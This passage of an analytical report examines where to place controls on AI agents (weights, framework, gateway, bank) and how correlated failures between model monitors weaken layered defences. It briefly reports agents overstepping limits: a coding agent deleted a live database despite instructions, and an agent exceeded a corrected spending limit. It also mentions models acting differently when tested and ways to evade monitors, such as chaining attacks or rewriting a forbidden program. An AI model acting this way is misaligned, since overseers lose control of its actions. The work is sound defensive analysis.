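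AIUC also has several roles in the scheme. It wrote the standard and issues the certificate. Schellman explains that AIUC's team also helps an applicant fix gaps and then runs the technical tests, before a separate auditor examines the evidence. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could become a source of "correlated false confidence". It also says that certification does not guarantee safety and that a bank must still examine its own set-up. The outside auditor and frequent retests make the scheme considerably better than a company's own word, but a reader of the certificate should ask for the test results and the exact version tested.

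A certificate is of little use against a dishonest deployer, because the deployer requests the audit and chooses which agent to submit. The owner with the shell company would submit an agent that passes or not submit one.

### Which layer is easiest to check?

An outsider can check controls in the infrastructure most easily, followed by those in the framework and then those in the model's weights. This order depends partly on who runs the control, so the table lists a bank's checks separately from the firm's own gateway.

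| Control | Does it exist? | Is it in use? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's payment checks | Ask the bank, or attempt a test payment | The same test on the live service shows this | Test each rule |
| The firm's gateway or sandbox | Read the policy | Compare the gateway's log with the bank's records, or use attestation | Test each rule, then attack the system |
| Framework code | Read the code, if the firm allows it | Use attestation, or trust the firm | Test each coded rule, and sample any check that relies on a model |
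| Training in the weights | Infer it from behaviour and training records | Compare fingerprints, with the provider's help | Sample many situations, and allow for test awareness |

Infrastructure controls are the easiest for an outsider to check because their rules concern things an outsider can observe, such as an account number or a blocked connection, and because someone other than the deployer often holds the records. If the deployer runs the gateway and keeps the only log, checking the gateway is about as hard as checking the orchestration framework, though the bank statement still shows payments that bypassed it.

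Controls in the framework are easier for an outsider to check than controls in the weights, because people can read the framework's rules and test them case by case. They are harder to check than controls in the infrastructure, because the deployer can rewrite the framework at any time and its code differs from one product to the next.

The weights come last mainly because of the third claim, that the control works. Training has to work in every situation the agent might meet, but an inspector can test only a sample of them, and the model may behave differently if it detects a test. Checking which model is in use is much easier, since a file of weights stays the same until somebody retrains it, while a firm may edit its gateway policy every week. If hosted-model providers offered attestation, an insurer could be nearly certain which model was reading the firm's invoices, but could still only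 estimate from samples how often it would pay a forged one.

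## How should control be divided among the layers?

A second layer of control is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that everyone recommends layered defences without saying how much a layer adds. Working that out requires knowing how often two layers fail in the same case, a figure firms rarely have.

### When do layers add up?

Suppose the invoice firm has two checks, and each misses one forged invoice in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same invoice is

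0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. With *p* as the failure rate of each check, the chance of a joint failure is about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.001 + 0.000081,

or roughly once in 1,000. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. A third check with the same weakness would hardly change the result, while halving β would nearly halve it.

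Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the ten are no better than one.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks failed together on 560 agent actions that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 coded rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were language models that read the action and gave a verdict.

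| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model failed together about as often as independent checks would, but the two models failed together nearly five times as often. Using models from different companies helped little. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to only about 1.3 independent checks.

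These results describe ordinary errors, because nobody in the experiment was trying to beat the checks. An attacker would look for something that gets past both, so β is probably higher for attacks than for accidents. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the model, too few for Yang to establish that the two are independent. On another team's set of risky commands, most checks missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and models were about halfway between independent and fully linked.

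An independent control must also be effective. The rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked involving cloud services, which they weren't written for. Adding rules for cloud services would have looked like a clear improvement to a firm that tested them alone, because they cut the rule set's overall misses by a fifth, but they stopped nothing new once three models were also checking.

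### What makes layers fail together?

The most obvious shared cause is using one model as both agent and checker. If the model reads the forged note as routine when it prepares the payment, a second copy will probably read it the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models have more errors in common if they share a developer or base architecture, and also if they are more accurate. In a test based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong 1.66 times as often as the difficulty of the cases and the model's accuracy would predict. Two weaker models showed no such excess, so waiting for better models may not solve the problem.

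A checker from another model family is still worth having. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that in one comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, though it did not remove their shared blind spot.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people write separate programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places.

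A person can also cause both controls to fail. If one administrator can edit both the framework's payment rule and the gateway's account list, anyone who steals that administrator's password can defeat both. Two honest administrators may still copy the same wrong policy into both places. And if both checks look up account numbers in the supplier file, a single false entry there gets past them, even if the code works correctly.

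Dung and Mai add that an organisation may be unwilling to give up performance for safety, a cause of failure that affects nearly every kind of safeguard. They compared seven ways of making models safe, mostly through training, against seven possible causes of failure, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of those causes. At the invoice firm, a manager under pressure with 600 invoices waiting at the end of the financial year could switch off the approvals and the gateway's checks on the same afternoon.

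Blycha and colleagues recommend dividing safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations. For the invoice firm, dividing them among organisations probably matters most. The bank's payee check uses the bank's own records and staff, so neither a bad entry in the firm's supplier file nor a hurried manager at the firm changes its result.

### Precise rules and vague ones

Before choosing a layer for a rule, a firm needs to know what kind of enforcement the rule allows. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, sorts policies by how precisely they can be defined and how firmly they can be enforced.

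A policy with a concrete definition, such as a list of forbidden words, should be enforced deterministically in code. A vague policy, such as "prevent hateful speech", can only be enforced statistically, by a trained model that will make some mistakes. Baracaldo accepts statistical enforcement where nothing better exists. A middle option is for software to break a vague job into small steps and check or repeat each one.

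Using a prompt to enforce a rule that code could enforce is a mistake. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for a case where a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Access controls on the database could have prevented that. Prompts are still useful for guiding the agent towards a sensible plan. For example, stating the payment cap in the prompt helps the invoice agent avoid proposing payments that the gateway will refuse.

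*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 policies from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Only 17% were solely about reasoning, communication or style. Another 38% required checking a file's contents, 29% concerned a single event such as running a command, and 16% depended on the order of events or on where data had come from.

So for 83% of the policies, software could in principle observe whether the agent had followed them. But only about a quarter of those were complete enough to enforce as written. "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, doesn't specify which command runs the tests. An invoice firm's rules may be easier to complete, since they mostly concern accounts and amounts.

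A firm can sometimes make a vague rule precise by giving up some of its meaning, as when it requires a telephone call for every new bank account. Baracaldo's scheme helps to find such cases, but it offers little guidance on who should run the mechanism. That choice matters because even a deterministic rule can't constrain an owner who can delete it.

### Where should a control go?

Four questions cover both the rule and the people around it:

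- Can anyone state the rule in terms that this layer can check?
- Does the action pass through this layer in a readable form?
- Is the layer out of the adversary's hands?
- Can a customer, insurer or regulator hold somebody to running it?

Often, no single layer both has the information needed to judge a command and handles every command. The model has the context to identify the command that runs the tests, but every command has to run through the operating system. A check on the agent's tool requests will miss a forbidden command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier.

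In Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, the agent translates a policy into an exact rule, and the kernel enforces it on everything the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but can't loosen those loaded before it started. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules a model had written in advance prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour seen without them, and the system slowed agents' work by about 2%. ActPlane doesn't read the contents of files, and an agent that writes its own version of a forbidden program can get around a rule that names the original.

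The table applies the four questions to three quite different jobs.

| | Payment limit for the invoice agent | Refusal to help with a weapon | Mass fraud by a deployer using open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check the rule? | Framework, gateway and bank | A model that reads the conversation | Nobody for fraud in general; banks and email services for some signs of it |
| Where is the action readable? | Gateway and bank | The model and its provider | In pieces, at email services and banks |
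| What can't the adversary change? | The gateway, if the adversary is the agent; the bank's rules, if it is the owner | A hosted model and its provider's monitoring | Other people's systems |
| Who can be held to it? | The firm and its bank | A few developers | Banks, and some email services and hosts |
| Where to put the control | Gateway, with a second limit at the bank | Training and the provider's monitoring | No single place is enough |

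The gateway is the best place for the payment limit of €50,000 a day, because the agent can't change the gateway and every payment should pass through it. Training the model adds almost nothing, since the limit is a number. If the bank can set its own limit on the account, that limit will cover payments that bypass the gateway. The firm should let somebody other than the gateway's administrator raise the bank's limit. Neither limit does much to stop an owner who wants the money sent, since the owner can ask the bank for a higher one.

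A gateway can't enforce a rule against helping users make chemical weapons. If it blocked every message that named a dangerous chemical, it would stop chemistry teachers and miss anyone who used a code word. A bank can still stop a bad payment after the agent sends it, but a dangerous answer does its damage once the user reads it. The control therefore has to act before or during the reply, which leaves the model's training and the provider's filters.

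The model's refusals and the filters are both statistical and may rely on similar models, so the developer shouldn't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. The provider's later review of the account's whole history is more independent because it draws on more information. A deployer with open weights can remove the refusals, the filters and the review, and filtered training data would only delay that deployer.

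A thief might use an open-weight model to email fraudulent bank details to a packaging company's customers. The thief would control the model's weights, the orchestration framework and the network gateway. An email service might notice thousands of similar messages, and a customer's bank might notice the wrong name on the account. But each handles only one part of the operation, and that part can look ordinary.

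This leaves a gap that better engineering by honest deployers can't close. Nobody who can see the whole scheme has both the power and the duty to stop it. The remaining checks protect victims one at a time, so they work poorly against an agent that can send letters in bulk. If those checks stop 99% of the letters from working, a gang that writes 400 by hand gets four payments, while an agent that sends 40,000 gets 400.

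The thief's bank is probably the best place to narrow the gap, because the money has to arrive somewhere. Payments from 400 strangers into a new account are easier to notice than one payment leaving each customer's account. The thief can spread the money over many borrowed accounts, but that takes time and brings in accomplices who might talk. Even so, the bank can notice the pattern only after some victims have paid, and giving banks more power to freeze accounts worsens the problem of wrongful refusals by private gatekeepers.

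### When agents cross organisations

The placement test is harder to apply when the invoice firm's agent deals with agents that other companies run. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may agree on common rules, or the agents may interact in an open environment with no common authority. With each step from the first situation to the third, the deploying firm can apply fewer of the controls itself.

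In one example, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During the negotiations, which take several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller may already be shipping the goods, so the company can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

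The limit was precise and the company's own system held the correct figure, but it was checked at the wrong time. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its authority just before it commits, and that both agents first exchange a structured statement of the terms. The marketplace could also delay completion so that a person has time to object. The buyer can't put these last two controls in place without cooperation from the marketplace or the seller.

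Even a structured statement can mislead if the two companies use words differently. "Authorised" might mean that a manager has approved this purchase, or only that the agent is allowed to buy things. Companies that share rules therefore need to share definitions too. They also need records that can be combined, because each company normally logs only its own side. Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant sign the record of what its agents did. The signature stops a participant from changing its account later without being noticed, though it doesn't prove that the account is true.

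Shared causes of failure are harder to find when agents belong to different organisations. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent may run on the same model and misread a clause in the same way. Neither company can find out that they share a model unless their agreement requires them to disclose which models they use.

When agents interact in the open, nobody has the authority to require any of this. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any unknown agent may be hostile, and then either restricting what one's own agent can do or relying on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, which are still immature. For an agent that handles money, restriction looks much safer. If the invoice agent hands a payment to a currency agent, which passes it to a third company's agent, the firm's gateway is the last point it administers. The gateway should release no more money than the firm could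 afford to lose, whatever the other agents promise.

Reid and colleagues set aside cases where someone breaks the agreed rules, so their scheme offers little protection against a dishonest participant. The others can cite the shared rules to exclude that participant, but only after they discover the breach.

### The case for one strong layer

Dividing control has drawbacks, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the best argument for concentrating enforcement. A team with limited time can study one small monitor outside the model closely, but may have to split its attention among five partial controls. The paper also cites research in which attackers prepared separate attacks on a model and on the model guarding it, then combined them to get past both. If a determined attacker can defeat each weak layer in turn, a firm may do better to spend its money on one layer that can withstand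 attack.

Duplicate rules can also become inconsistent. In the hardware purchase, the agent's memory contained one limit and the access system another. The mistake would not have mattered if the agent had been required to check a single authoritative copy before every commitment. Baracaldo wants all of an application's policies to be visible in one place, partly because policies can conflict. One rule might forbid an agent to send email while another requires it to alert an emergency contact when a user talks of self-harm. If different teams own those rules, they may not discover the conflict until someone needs help.

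False alarms also add up, because any one layer can stop a legitimate action. If three layers each independently stop 5% of harmless actions, together they stop about 14%. The rate for a single layer is hard to predict. In Yang's experiments, a model recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged six of 379 harmless actions under one set of conditions and 76 under another.

The argument for one layer is strongest for precise rules in a system run by one honest organisation. It doesn't extend to the weapon request, because this kind of monitor can't recognise such a request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that formal policy languages can't express terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful", and it supports safeguards in the model as long as the monitor decides separately. A single layer also has one policy and often one administrator, and a second layer is supposed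 to guard against failures in either.

A reasonable compromise is to give each precise rule one authoritative home, and to add a second control only where a failure would be expensive and the second control works differently. The firm can estimate whether that is worthwhile. Suppose it receives 12,500 invoices a year, of which 30 are forged for €48,200 each, and its first check misses one forgery in 100. The expected loss is

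30 × 0.01 × €48,200 = €14,460 a year.

A second check that catches nine-tenths of the remaining forgeries saves about €13,000. If each false alarm costs €15 of a clerk's time, wrongly holding 1% of all invoices costs about €1,900, so the check is well worth having. At 10%, the false alarms cost about €18,800 and the firm loses money. A check that shares most of the first one's weaknesses, and catches only a tenth of the remaining forgeries, saves about €1,400, which is less than the false alarms cost even at the 1% rate.

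The estimate includes only the firm's own losses. When an agent's failures would mainly harm people outside the firm, for example by leaking customers' bank details, the firm has less reason to pay for a second layer. An insurer or regulator may then have to require one.
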